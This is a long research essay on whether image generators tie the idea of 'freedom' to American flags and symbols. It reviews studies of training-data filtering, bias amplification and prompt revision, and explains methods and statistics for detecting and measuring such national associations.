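Many web captions have little to do with their pictures, so developers discard the pairs that don't match. They usually use OpenAI's CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, and keep the pairs above a cutoff. For LAION-5B, this step cut about 50 billion pairs to fewer than 6 billion, with a cutoff of 0.28 for the English part. DataComp's developers kept the top 30% of 12.8 billion pairs.

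In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) compared DataComp's pairs before and after this filtering step. The filter kept pairs related to Western countries more often than those related to other countries. It also kept pictures from stock-photo websites and American and British news sites at much higher rates than average. Some groups that were already rare in the unfiltered data lost a larger share of their pictures, which the researchers call "exclusion amplification".

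This way, one model's associations can enter the next model's training data. Suppose CLIP scores a picture of an American flag captioned "freedom" at 0.30, and a picture of South African voters in 1994 with the same caption at 0.26. With a cutoff of 0.28, only the flag picture would remain in the next generator's training data. These scores are invented, and no study has checked how the filter treats pictures of freedom. But CLIP also guided the generator that drew flags for freedom in 2021, so the possibility seems worth testing.

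The bias may depend partly on the model that does the filtering. Pouget and colleagues used a similar filter, trained on worldwide data, to remove about 60% of the picture-caption pairs, then repeated their comparison. The version of SigLIP trained on worldwide pairs still did better on the more diverse tests, so filtering for how well pictures match their captions doesn't have to remove the benefit of worldwide data.

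### Filtering for beauty

Some developers also select pictures by how attractive they are. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a program that scores each picture's attractiveness, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a collection chosen with it. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues found that the human ratings used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts (*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026).

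The researchers ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. About 97% of the pictures that scored at least 6 came from five of the museum's 19 departments: Asian Art, Photographs, European Paintings, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints. Researchers often use a stricter threshold of 6.5 to select high-quality pictures, and no pictures from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania met it.

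The predictor also gives low scores to some Western art. None of the museum's 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, and that department had the lowest median score. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects, which would lower the scores of sculpture and pottery from anywhere. In a second collection, of mostly modern art, realist paintings had a median score of 5.87 and Pop Art had 5.05. None of the 107 works by Andy Warhol reached 6.5.

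This filter's effect on national symbols is therefore unclear. The filter probably favours realistic scenes in a Western or Japanese style, but a photograph of a flag in front of a sunset could come from almost any country.

### What accompanies the word "freedom"?

The most useful evidence would be the number of LAION pictures with "freedom" or "liberty" in their captions, and the share of them that show American flags. The same figures for other ideals would provide a comparison. Researchers can already search LAION's captions by word, and vision-language models can recognise flags, so this looks feasible. Without these figures, the argument that training data explains the skew for freedom depends on the data's general lean towards America and on the way CLIP learns from captions.

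Stock photographers often set out to illustrate an abstract word, whereas many other pictures on the web just happen to have one in the caption. They also have a commercial reason to choose a symbol that buyers will recognise at once. Stock sites are among the largest sources in the collection that Taylor and colleagues examined, and the similarity filter keeps their pictures at high rates. So a fairly small number of photographers and agencies might have a large influence on how generators depict ideals. Nobody seems to have studied whether stock libraries typically illustrate freedom with flags, birds or open roads.

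### Do generators exaggerate what is in their data?

Even a full count of the flags in the training data wouldn't settle the question, because a generator could draw flags more often than they appear in that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this kind of exaggeration for gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Those generators are old, but the reasoning applies to any generator and any kind of skew.

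For each of 62 occupations, the researchers sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it. They also generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They defined amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. In the paper's example, 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, but only 10% of the generated ones are. The amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

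Across all the occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average amplification of 12.57 points. But 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender, unlike the prompts, and people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A prompt that just says "mechanic" most resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the pictures with those captions show fewer women.

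The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with training captions that were more like the prompts.

| Captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions closest to the prompt in wording | 6.76 |
| Closest captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
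| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

Better matching removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The last figure is lower partly because many of the captions specified a gender. Among captions that didn't, the amplification was 2.05 points. So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the patterns in its data, and some of the remaining amplification may come from other differences between captions and prompts.

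The cause of the skew makes little difference to users. Someone who types "engineer" still gets pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women, whether the generator exaggerated the imbalance in its training data or reproduced the proportions in images whose captions resemble the prompt.

The same effect could make a generator's flags more American than its training data. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of flags, of which 53 are American. The captions name the country for 38 of the American flags and 42 of the 47 others, because people who photograph a foreign flag usually say whose it is. American flags then account for 47.5% of the captions that name a country, the same as the North American share in Re-LAION. But 15 of the 20 flags whose captions name no country are American. A generator that learned these patterns perfectly would draw an American flag 75% of the time when given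 only the prompt "a flag", though only 53% of its training flags were American.

The number of unlabelled American flags in this example is invented, and a real collection might not follow the pattern. But the example shows why Basu and colleagues' country counts could understate the American default. The counts include only captions that name a place, and a prompt that names no country is most like the captions they leave out.

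Seshadri and colleagues also describe a case involving nationality. Training captions used the word "president" for the heads of companies, charities and sports teams, as well as heads of state. But when given the prompt "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion tended to draw a national leader, often an American one. The captions closest to that prompt were also mostly about national leaders, often US presidents. The researchers chose these examples by hand and didn't count them, but the examples suggest that a short prompt can bring out one national meaning of a word that has several meanings.

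### How much of a skew can the data predict?

A larger study also found a close link between data and output. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic tools to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. For many words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in images generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line relationship explained 63% to 64% of the variation between words.

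The words with the most one-sided training pictures generally had the most one-sided output. This pattern doesn't rule out amplification, because a generator that doubled every imbalance would also fit a straight line perfectly. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had also learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, so some of the unexplained variation may reflect differences between the two collections.

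Girrbach and colleagues got no clear result for ethnicity because too few of the pictures for each word showed people who weren't white. A similar study of national symbols could have the same problem. American flags might appear beside "freedom" often enough to analyse, while Kenyan or Peruvian flags might appear only a few times.

Some skews don't seem to come directly from the training data. Basu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.3 draw 250 pictures for each combination of subject and country, such as cars in India, and compared them with training pictures that had short captions. On average, the training pictures were 2.7 times as diverse. The generated Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while the training pictures showed many kinds of car. The car comparison is based on a few examples, and longer prompts might have produced more variety. Still, it suggests that a generator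 can reduce a varied set of pictures to a stereotype. Guidance might encourage this by favouring whatever is most distinctive about a country.

### Rewriting the prompt

The generator that drew flags for freedom in 2021 worked directly from the user's words, so prompt revision can't explain those flags. Users of newer commercial systems usually can't turn off prompt revision, and the ordinary web interfaces don't show them the rewritten prompt.

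*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* examined this step separately, using a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW. The set is based on 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", in 14 areas of life that include housing, politics and religion. Each description appears once in English with no country named, and in 31 versions that name a place and are written in a language people use there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. That makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers submitted them to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 between January 2025 and April 2026.

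The revisions add a lot of detail. DALL-E 3 expanded "a family" into a picnic in a park, with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Imagen expanded "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, and described their hairstyles and clothes. Neither revision named a country.

### Which country changes the revision least?

The audit's first measure, the contextual markedness score, shows how much naming a country changes the revised prompt:

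CMS = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

Here e₀ is the embedding of the revised prompt when the user names no country, and e_c is the embedding when the user names country c. If both revisions have the same embedding, the score is 0. The score for each country is an average over the prompts.

The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, with 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest score, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high.

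Part of this ranking may reflect language. The American and British prompts are in English, like the ones that name no country, while most of the others differ in both language and country. Comparing the United States with the United Kingdom is fairer, and the gap between them is only 0.03 to 0.04 at either end of the range. A low score could also occur because the language model adds few distinctive details when a user mentions the United States, even if its revisions of ordinary prompts contain nothing American. The scores are evidence of an American default in the revised text, but they don't show that revision creates it.

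### How Finland becomes snow

The second measure, the cultural flattening score, is meant to show whether the language model uses the same few words for a country whatever the topic. The researchers collected the words that each system added to the prompts and removed place names. They then gave a high weight to words that the system often added for one country but rarely for others. The score combines two fractions:

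- Prevalence is the share of the different words added for a country that count as distinctive, meaning that their weight is in the top quarter for that system.
- Spread is the share of prompts for that country to which the system added at least one of its ten most distinctive words.

CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

If 18% of the words added for a country are distinctive, and 90% of its prompts receive at least one of the top ten, the score is (0.18 + 0.90)/2, or 0.54. Swiss and Nordic prompts scored about this high. All three Swiss language versions scored above 0.48, and Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

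The researchers say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but a simple average doesn't require both to be high. A country with 0.54 on both measures would get the same score as the one in the example. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts, spread was 77% to 96% but prevalence was only 15% to 22%, so their high scores come mostly from repeating a few words. This repetition is still a form of flattening, and it affects some of the richest countries in Europe.

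The repeated words are familiar national clichés. Prompts about Finland get snow, pine and birch, even when the topic is advertising or politics. Those about Switzerland get Alps, chalets and fondue, and those about Egypt get pyramids and sphinxes. GPT-Image put a lawyer in Finland in front of snow-dusted buildings and added a subtle Finnish flag. DALL-E 3 gave an Australian opposition politician the Sydney Opera House as a backdrop and a koala in the foreground. For America, the ten most distinctive words DALL-E 3 added include "suburban", "picket", "baseball" and "eagle".

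### Does the rewriting change the picture?

Similar words and pictures don't prove that one caused the other, because an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even if the prompt doesn't mention them. To test whether the wording changes the pictures, the researchers gave SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions. They used only English prompts, for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated the scores from the descriptions.

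The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. These scores aren't on the same scale as those for the revised prompts, which are averages of prevalence and spread. Some individual scores here are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions, and the paper's appendix describes the score as prevalence plus spread. If the scores are sums, halving them makes them comparable, and the rise is from roughly 0.37 to 0.43 for SDXL and from 0.42 to 0.49 for FLUX.2.

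The United Kingdom accounts for much of the rise. Its score in FLUX.2 rose by 0.44, while the American score rose by 0.007 and the Indian score by 0.02. Without the United Kingdom, FLUX.2's average would have risen by only about 0.04 on the paper's scale.

British flags account for a large part of this change. Descriptions of FLUX.2's British pictures mentioned the Union Jack about 12% of the time with the original prompts and 40% with the revised ones. For SDXL, the share rose from 2% to 18%. The same image models received both sets of prompts, so this is good evidence that a language model can add a national flag to a picture by revising the prompt, even when the user asked only for an everyday scene in that country.

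The method may be worse at detecting American flags, because the researchers removed the names of countries and nationalities before looking for distinctive words. This turned "American flag" into "flag", which could appear in descriptions of pictures from any country, but left "Union Jack" unchanged. The American results therefore can't show whether revision added the Stars and Stripes.

India was a partial exception. Even with the original prompts, the image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry, so these stereotypes didn't depend on the revision. The revised prompts added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. They also removed some signs of poverty from SDXL's Indian pictures; mentions of unpaved ground, for example, fell from 6.7% to zero.

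The main test covers four English-speaking contexts and one company's prompt revisions. A smaller test on Switzerland helped separate the effect of revision from the effect of language. Translating the prompts into German, French or Italian mostly changed details with no obvious national meaning, such as billboards and stovetops, whereas revising the English prompts introduced fondue and lederhosen. This extends the result to Switzerland, but not to Finland or Egypt. Commercial image models might also respond differently to the same revisions.

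DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 50% of the Russian-language ones about Russia, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries. Refused prompts produced no revision to analyse, so the DALL-E 3 results also leave out many of the cases where flags and other state symbols seem most likely.

WORLDVIEW also contains everyday scenes rather than ideals. A language model that turns "a family" into people of five ethnic backgrounds might turn "freedom" into a bird, a crowd from many nations or a field of American flags.

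## How can an unprompted national association be detected and measured?

The most direct method is to generate many pictures from a prompt such as "freedom", count the national symbols in them, and compare the results with those for other concepts. Researchers have also built tools that automate parts of this work, some of which search for biases that nobody has specified in advance. No published study seems to have used any of these tools to test the link between freedom and America.

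The measures from earlier studies don't fill this gap. The effective number doesn't account for nationality, Zhao and Liu used their flag scale only with prompts that named a country, and the markedness and flattening scores mainly describe revised prompts.

### Association tests

The Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, times people as they sort words and pictures using two keys. Most people respond faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists interpret this as a sign that people associate flowers with pleasantness more than they do insects. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the test to image generators by replacing response times with the similarity between pictures.

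The test needs two concepts and two attributes. For freedom, the concepts could be "freedom" and "patience", and the attributes "American" and "French". The generator draws each concept on its own, with the word "American" added, and with the word "French" added. Each picture x from a prompt without an attribute then gets a score:

Asc(x) = mean cos(x, a) − mean cos(x, b)

Here a stands for the American pictures of the same concept, b for the French ones, and cos for the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. The final statistic is

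S = mean Asc(freedom pictures) − mean Asc(patience pictures)

Suppose the freedom pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 to the American pictures and 0.74 to the French ones, while the patience pictures have 0.77 and 0.74. The differences are 0.06 for freedom and 0.03 for patience, so S is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. Half of the American leaning in the freedom pictures also appears in the patience pictures, and the subtraction removes it. This makes S a better test of the freedom claim than a simple comparison with American pictures, which would also pick up a general American default.

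Dividing the difference between the two concepts by the standard deviation gives an effect size, d, as in Wolfe and Caliskan's test of CLIP. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. To get a p-value, the program shuffles the pictures between the two concepts 1,000 times and counts how often shuffling produces a larger difference.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, flowers were more closely associated with pleasantness than insects were (S = 0.033, effect size d = 1.49, p < 0.001). The difference between musical instruments and weapons was smaller and not statistically significant (d = 0.53, p = 0.118). Yet when three students looked at samples of the pictures, they associated 100% of the flower pictures and 15% of the insect pictures with pleasantness, compared with 90% for instruments and 5% for weapons, a difference of 85 percentage points for both pairs. This small sample suggests that the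 effect size is a poor guide to how strong an association looks to people.

The test also doesn't identify what makes two pictures similar, which could be a flag, a suburban street or the lighting. If the generator draws "American freedom" with flags and "French freedom" with cafés, the test might count a picture with any country's flag as American. The *T2IAT* paper adds that CLIP's own biases may affect the measurement, which is a serious concern here because CLIP has American associations.

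### Searching for biases nobody has named

An association test requires the researcher to suspect a particular bias. Two tools from 2023 and 2024 instead had a language model suggest what to look for. In *OpenBias* (2024), the language model reads a set of captions and proposes possible biases, each with a question and a list of answers. The generator draws pictures from the captions, and a vision-language model answers the questions. If there are K possible answers and p is the share of pictures that get each one, the severity of the bias is

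severity = 1 + (Σ p log p) / log K

The severity is 0 if all the answers are equally common and 1 if every picture gets the same answer, so an even split counts as the ideal. The score also depends on how the language model divides up the answers. Suppose 70 pictures contain a flag, of which 60 are American, four British, three French and three South African. With the answers "American" and "other", the severity is 0.41. With all four countries as answers, it is 0.59, though the pictures are the same. The four-country score would also be the same if the American and French counts were swapped, so readers need to see the answers as well as the score.

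Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, had GPT-3.5 propose possible biases for a single prompt and write alternative versions of the prompt for each. The generator, an early Stable Diffusion model, drew 48 pictures per version, and a vision-language model listed what was in them. To compare two sets of pictures, the program counts how often each item appears in both:

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

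Suppose "flag" appears 20 times and "bird" 25 times for "freedom", while "flag" appears 30 times and "bird" 10 times for "American freedom". The score is (20 + 10)/(30 + 25), or about 0.55. If the scores for French, Indian and Kenyan freedom were all near 0.2, the gap would indicate an American leaning.

One of the paper's examples is quite close to the freedom claim. For the prompt "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly generated images that the vision-language model labelled as Greek philosophers. The prompt named no country, so this is an unprompted national association, and it was detected without anyone specifying Greece beforehand.

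However, this kind of search can easily miss an association. People who judged which biases might apply to each of 100 prompts agreed with 90% of the biases GPT-3.5 had proposed, but GPT-3.5 had proposed only 54% of the biases they identified. It did better on common social biases such as gender, finding 87%. National symbols are a less familiar topic, so 54% is probably the better guide. Newer language models may well propose more, and researchers don't need a model to propose an association they already suspect, such as one with the American flag.

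A later tool, *AutoDebias* (2025), correctly detected 91.6% of the biases in its own benchmark, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. The benchmark included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to handle. The researchers also removed ambiguous pictures, so accuracy on ordinary output would probably be lower.

*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce biased pictures. A language model writes 15 short prompts, the program keeps the five that produce the most biased pictures, and the language model writes variations on them for the next round. To score a prompt, the program generates 15 pictures from it and has the language model write 15 interpretations of the prompt. It then uses CLIP to check whether each interpretation has a matching picture and each picture a matching interpretation. For "a photo of a nurse",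 the interpretations include male nurses, and if no picture showed one, that would count as bias.

The score agreed fairly well with people's judgements of which sets of pictures looked less biased (a correlation of 0.71 over 40 comparisons). On occupations, its ranking also matched real-world imbalances slightly better than OpenBias's did (0.72 against 0.64). Among four generators, the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored as the least biased and FLUX.1 Schnell as the most biased. Generators score as less biased when they cover more interpretations, so this result fits the evidence that newer generators draw a narrow range of scenes. It is not direct evidence about nationality.

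Using a language model's interpretations as the baseline creates a problem for the freedom claim. If the language model interprets freedom as "an American flag at sunset" and "a bald eagle over a canyon", a generator that draws exactly those pictures will seem unbiased. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may be biased and ask it for diverse interpretations, but they don't test this for national symbols.

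### Detectors with a feature for American patriotism

A different approach breaks each picture into features that people can name. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (Tang, Lagzian and colleagues, 2025) introduced LanSE, which relies mainly on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct an embedding from a few active units. Each network in LanSE had 15,000 units, of which at most 32 could be active at once. This limit encourages each unit to respond to one recognisable thing, such as buses or snowy mountains.

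Tang and colleagues trained 200 of these networks and 50 related ones on pictures and their captions. A vision-language model then described what the examples that strongly activated each unit had in common. The researchers removed units with unreliable descriptions, which left 5,309.

Several of LanSE's features concern American symbols. In one example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was given the prompt "A backpacker in the mountains wearing an american flag". The resulting picture activated features for American patriotism, American military and patriotic imagery, and symbols representing the United States, as well as a more general feature for national flags. In principle, one could run LanSE on thousands of pictures of freedom and measure how often these features activate.

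The example doesn't show that this would work, because the prompt mentions an American flag. The main version of LanSE uses both the caption and the picture, so the word "american" may have activated some of the features. Tang and colleagues also built a version that uses only the picture, which would be the better choice. A feature for military imagery was also active, although the prompt mentions no soldiers, so the features may partly reflect what usually accompanies a flag.

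In 93% of cases, people agreed that a picture matched the description of the feature it activated. This measures how often a detection is right, but not how many symbols LanSE misses. Several features have almost the same meaning, so adding up their activations would count one flag more than once. LanSE can detect a pattern only if it is common enough in the training pictures, which came largely from collections such as MS-COCO and Flickr30k. A detector trained on these pictures might have five features for American patriotism and none for Kenyan patriotism, which would make the generator look more American than it is.

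### Counting by hand

People can mark national symbols directly, and their labels remain the standard for checking any automatic detector. The main disadvantages are cost and the need for clear rules. For *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2025) worked alone to code 80 pictures of pastors, rappers, judges and poets, recording whether the main person appeared white and whether they appeared male. Ferreira describes the study as exploratory and notes that the method would be hard to scale up.

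In the study, all 40 pictures of pastors and judges had a white man as the main subject, but women appeared in the background of 29. A coder who looked only at the main subject would have recorded no women, and could miss a small flag on a distant building in the same way. The prompts were short stories of three to five sentences, and the people in the pictures were less varied than Ferreira had expected from shorter prompts. A result for the single word "freedom" may therefore not apply to a paragraph about it.

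### A worked test of the freedom claim

As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher generates 200 pictures from the prompt "freedom" and 200 from "patience", a concept with no obvious national meaning. Of the freedom pictures, 60 contain an American symbol and 10 contain another country's. Of the patience pictures, 6 contain an American symbol.

American symbols appear in 30% of the freedom pictures and 3% of the patience pictures, a difference of 27 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

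(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.03 and 200 pictures in each group, the margin is 6.8 points, so the interval runs from about 20 to 34 points. The random seeds are very unlikely to explain a difference this large. American symbols also make up 60 of the 70 national symbols for freedom, or 86%, with an interval of about 76% to 92%.

The claim that the generator links freedom with the United States in particular depends on both the number of pictures with American symbols and the number with other countries' symbols. If 60 pictures had contained American symbols and another 60 had contained French, Indian or South African ones, the generator would be linking freedom with nations in general.

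### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To check thousands of pictures, the researcher would probably use a vision-language model as the detector. Its raw count will be wrong in a predictable way that depends on its sensitivity (the share of pictures with an American symbol that it catches) and its specificity (the share of pictures without one that it leaves unmarked). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If only 3% of the patience pictures contained an American symbol, that judge would flag about 32% of them, and nearly all of those would be false alarms.

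Epidemiologists have a correction for this, which they developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the counts in the worked test came from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the true rate for freedom would be (0.30 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88, or about 32%. The true rate for patience would be (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88, or about 1%.

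| | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| American symbols for "freedom" | 30% | 31.8% |
| American symbols for "patience" | 3% | 1.1% |
| Difference | 27 points | 30.7 points |
| Ratio | 10 to 1 | 28 to 1 |

The correction hardly affects the freedom figure, but it implies that about four of the six detections for patience were false alarms. It also nearly triples the ratio, so it is safer to report the difference than a ratio such as "28 times as often". A specificity of 97% instead of 98% would reduce the patience estimate to zero and leave the ratio undefined.

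The researcher must estimate the detector's error rates from pictures that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the detector wrongly marked two out of 100 pictures without American symbols, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the detector in the example, J is 0.88 and the margin of error grows by about 14%, but if J were 0.5, it would double. A weak detector can therefore produce an unbiased estimate that is too imprecise to be useful.

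### Detectors that share the generator's bias

The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate for both prompts. But a vision-language model and an image generator may have learned from similar web data, so the detector might be more likely to report an American flag in a blur of red and white stripes if the scene also suggests freedom. Suppose its specificity is 98% for patience but only 90% for freedom. The corrected rate for freedom would then fall from 32% to 25%. The link would still be strong, but detector errors alone could produce a weaker one.

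Chinchure and colleagues estimated that their vision-language model answered 18% of questions wrongly, and simulated the effect on their scores. The similarity scores changed by only 4.7% and the overall bias scores by 13.1%. But the simulation treated the errors as independent, so they partly cancelled out over many pictures. If a judge consistently mistakes other flags for American ones, its errors will not cancel out.

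Recent judges still have difficulty with cultural details. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) used pairs of pictures in which people had rated one as culturally more fitting. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, picked the same one 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that Chang and Chen trained for the task reached 83.5%. Recognising a large flag is much easier than judging whether a family meal looks Chinese, so these figures probably understate how well a judge would do here. The ten countries in the data don't include the United States, so the results don't show whether judges wrongly identify American culture in pictures.

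The best protection against detector errors is to have people label a random sample of pictures from each prompt and each generator, and to calculate the detector's error rates separately for each. The judge is also less likely to supply its own associations when asked "Is there a flag, and what is on it?", which a person can check, than when asked "Which country does this picture suggest?"

### Choosing what to compare freedom with

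Patience is an easy comparison for testing the claim about freedom, because an illustrator would hardly ever use a flag for it. Victory is a harder comparison, and if 40 of 200 pictures of it contained American symbols, the difference would shrink from 27 percentage points to 10, with an interval of about 2 to 18. A researcher who tried several concepts and reported only patience would exaggerate how specific the link is to freedom, so it is best to choose the comparison concepts before generating any pictures.

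Prompting the generator for "a flag" helps separate a link between freedom and America from a general habit of drawing flags as American. In the worked test, 35% of the freedom pictures contained a national symbol, and 86% of those symbols were American. Suppose for simplicity that all the symbols were flags, so about 30% of the freedom pictures contained an American flag. If 86% of the flags drawn for "a flag" were also American, the habit would account for the whole result, and the freedom prompt would matter only because it produces flags. If only half were American, the habit alone would produce American flags in 17.5% of the freedom pictures. The difference of about 12.5 percentage points would be evidence of a more specific link between freedom and America.

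These comparisons can show that an association exists and how strong it is, but not how often American symbols *should* appear. Ferreira argues that a generic scene has no correct balance of people, because a technology conference in Silicon Valley would have a different crowd from one in Nairobi. The same applies to the one-word prompt "freedom", so judging whether the association is too strong requires a standard from outside the pictures.

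### Raters who disagree and symbols that nations share

Simple agreement between two coders can be misleading when a symbol is rare. Suppose each coder marks six of the 200 patience pictures as containing an American symbol, but only three are the same pictures. They still agree on 194 of the 200, or 97%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

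Chance agreement here is 0.03² + 0.97², or 0.942, so kappa is only 0.48. If the coders each marked 60 of the freedom pictures and 52 of their choices were the same, their agreement would fall to 92%, but kappa would rise to 0.81. Coders should also work without knowing the prompt, since someone who knows a picture represents freedom may be more likely to see the Stars and Stripes in it.

Removing the difficult cases makes the results look cleaner than they are. Chang and Chen dropped about 9% of their pairs because people had rated the two pictures almost equally. That is reasonable when training a judge, but in a count of national symbols, whether a weak association appears may depend on the doubtful pictures.

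Some disagreement arises because the symbols are ambiguous. The Liberian flag has red and white stripes and a single white star on blue, so a generator's slightly garbled version of it could be mistaken for the American flag. An eagle might be the American bald eagle, but eagles are also emblems of Germany, Mexico and Poland, and an eagle in a picture of freedom may not be a national symbol at all. The Statue of Liberty was a gift from France, and Paris has copies of it.

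Researchers can report both a strict count and a loose one. Suppose 60 of 200 pictures are counted as American, 45 because they contain an unmistakable flag or monument and 15 because they contain only an eagle. The strict rate is then 22.5% and the loose rate is 30%. Both are far above the 3% for patience, so the conclusion wouldn't depend on the eagles. If a picture contains both American and French flags, the coders should record both countries, since choosing one would hide that the generator had mixed them.

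### Adding synonyms, languages and models

The interval of 20 to 34 points covers only the chance variation between pictures from the same two prompts, not the effect of wording the prompts differently. Suppose American symbols appear in 30% of pictures for "freedom", 12% for "being free" and 45% for "liberty", which may prompt pictures of the Statue of Liberty. The average is 29%, but another wording could easily give a very different figure, and generating more pictures from the same three prompts wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

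French *liberté* and Spanish *libertad* each cover both "freedom" and "liberty", so a fair comparison across languages needs both English words. Native speakers should check the translations. The comparison concept needs translating too, because otherwise a change in scenery caused by the language could look like a change in the meaning of freedom.

Testing three wordings in four languages on five models would involve 60 separate comparisons. With 200 pictures for each combination, the study would require 12,000 pictures of freedom and as many again for a comparison concept. Even if no model had any association, about three of the 60 comparisons would appear significant at the usual 5% level, so the researcher should adjust for the number of tests or analyse them together.

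Researchers can run the same measures on many models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) did so with an open-source toolkit, though its measures are general and don't count national symbols. Many publicly downloadable models are modified versions of a few originals, so 100 models don't give 100 independent results. A smaller selection from different developers would be more informative, especially if it included current commercial systems.

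For those systems, the researcher should test the product people actually use, as *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* recommends. The researcher should also save any revised prompts the company provides, because they can help show which model added the symbols.

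## Is the link a bias if people make it too?

Plenty of people would illustrate freedom with a flag, so a generator that does the same is copying a human habit. Some people would defend it on those grounds, since a symbol works only if viewers recognise it. Critics could answer that a product used worldwide shouldn't present one nation's convention as everybody's. Cetinic (2022), in *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models*, instead argues that no generator can be free of culture and that links like this one are worth studying.

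The evidence about people only partly supports the argument that the link isn't a bias because people make it too. People in many countries associate ideals such as freedom with a flag, but researchers have mostly asked them about their own country's flag. A generator that gives everyone the Stars and Stripes reproduces only the American version of that association.

### Whose convention is it?

A newspaper editor illustrating an article about freedom needs a picture that readers can interpret. Liu and Chilton counted the American flag as a success for much the same reason. Generators that express abstract ideas well also tend to vary their pictures less. Someone who types "freedom" rather than *liberté* also probably wants a picture that English speakers will understand.

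But most of the world's English speakers live outside the United States, so a convention shared by English speakers would have to hold in Glasgow, Toronto and Delhi as well. In *What do National Flags Stand For?*, Becker, Butz and colleagues (2017) asked roughly 1,800 university students what they thought of when they saw their national flag. The students, from 11 groups including Americans, Canadians, Indians, Scots and Turks, rated 26 concepts, including freedom, from 1 to 9. The researchers then looked for concepts whose ratings rose and fell together within each group.

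In most groups, people associated freedom with egalitarian concepts such as justice and equality, and nearly all the groups connected such concepts with their flag. American students did too, but they also connected their flag, less strongly, with power, aggression and obedience. Scots associated freedom with power instead, which the researchers attribute to the independence movement, and these were the concepts they connected most strongly with their flag. German students mainly connected theirs with sport. The American flag is therefore one of many that people connect with freedom, and English speakers don't share a single flag for it.

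The study doesn't show what the American flag means to non-Americans, because the students rated only their own country's flag. Becker and colleagues also excluded 388 students, mostly non-citizens, because earlier research had found that national symbols bring different concepts to mind for citizens and non-citizens. That finding is a reason to doubt that the American flag suggests freedom to everybody.

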